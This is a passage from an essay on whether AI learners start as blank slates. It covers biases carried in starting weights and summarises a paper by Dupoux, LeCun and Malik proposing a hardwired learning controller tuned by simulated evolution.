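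Two networks with the same architecture can therefore start with very different biases. Describing a network's layers and learning rule doesn't establish that it is blank, because its starting weights may contain the results of earlier training. Here, people still designed the prior, since they wrote the Bayesian model. The experiment was also about language, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for a prior about objects.

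The people who run the training also supply hidden structure, as Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. Engineers choose the data, decide when to switch from one kind of training to another, and check whether the system is improving. Children do much of this for themselves. The paper proposes a system with one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that decides what to learn from and when. The controller would be hardwired and wouldn't change during the system's life.

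LeCun is a surprising co-author for a paper stating that animals are "by no means a tabula rasa". This doesn't mean he has adopted Marcus's list, since the proposed controller mostly directs learning and contains no theory of objects. It would respond to some specific signals, but these can be very simple. For example, the paper suggests that infants' preference for faces amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a light background. Such a rule would take up little of a genome but greatly change what a child learns about.

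Dupoux and colleagues suggest finding the controller and the starting weights by simulated evolution. If φ stands for a learner's "genes", the search would look for the φ that minimises

L(φ) = the learner's total failure over a simulated lifetime.

Each lifetime would provide only one data point, so the search might need millions of lifetimes. The paper presents this as a blueprint and reports no experiments. Its authors think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. People would still have to choose the simulated worlds and decide what counts as failure. If those worlds were full of solid things that a learner had to find and pick up, evolution would tend to favor learners with something like the concept of an object built in.
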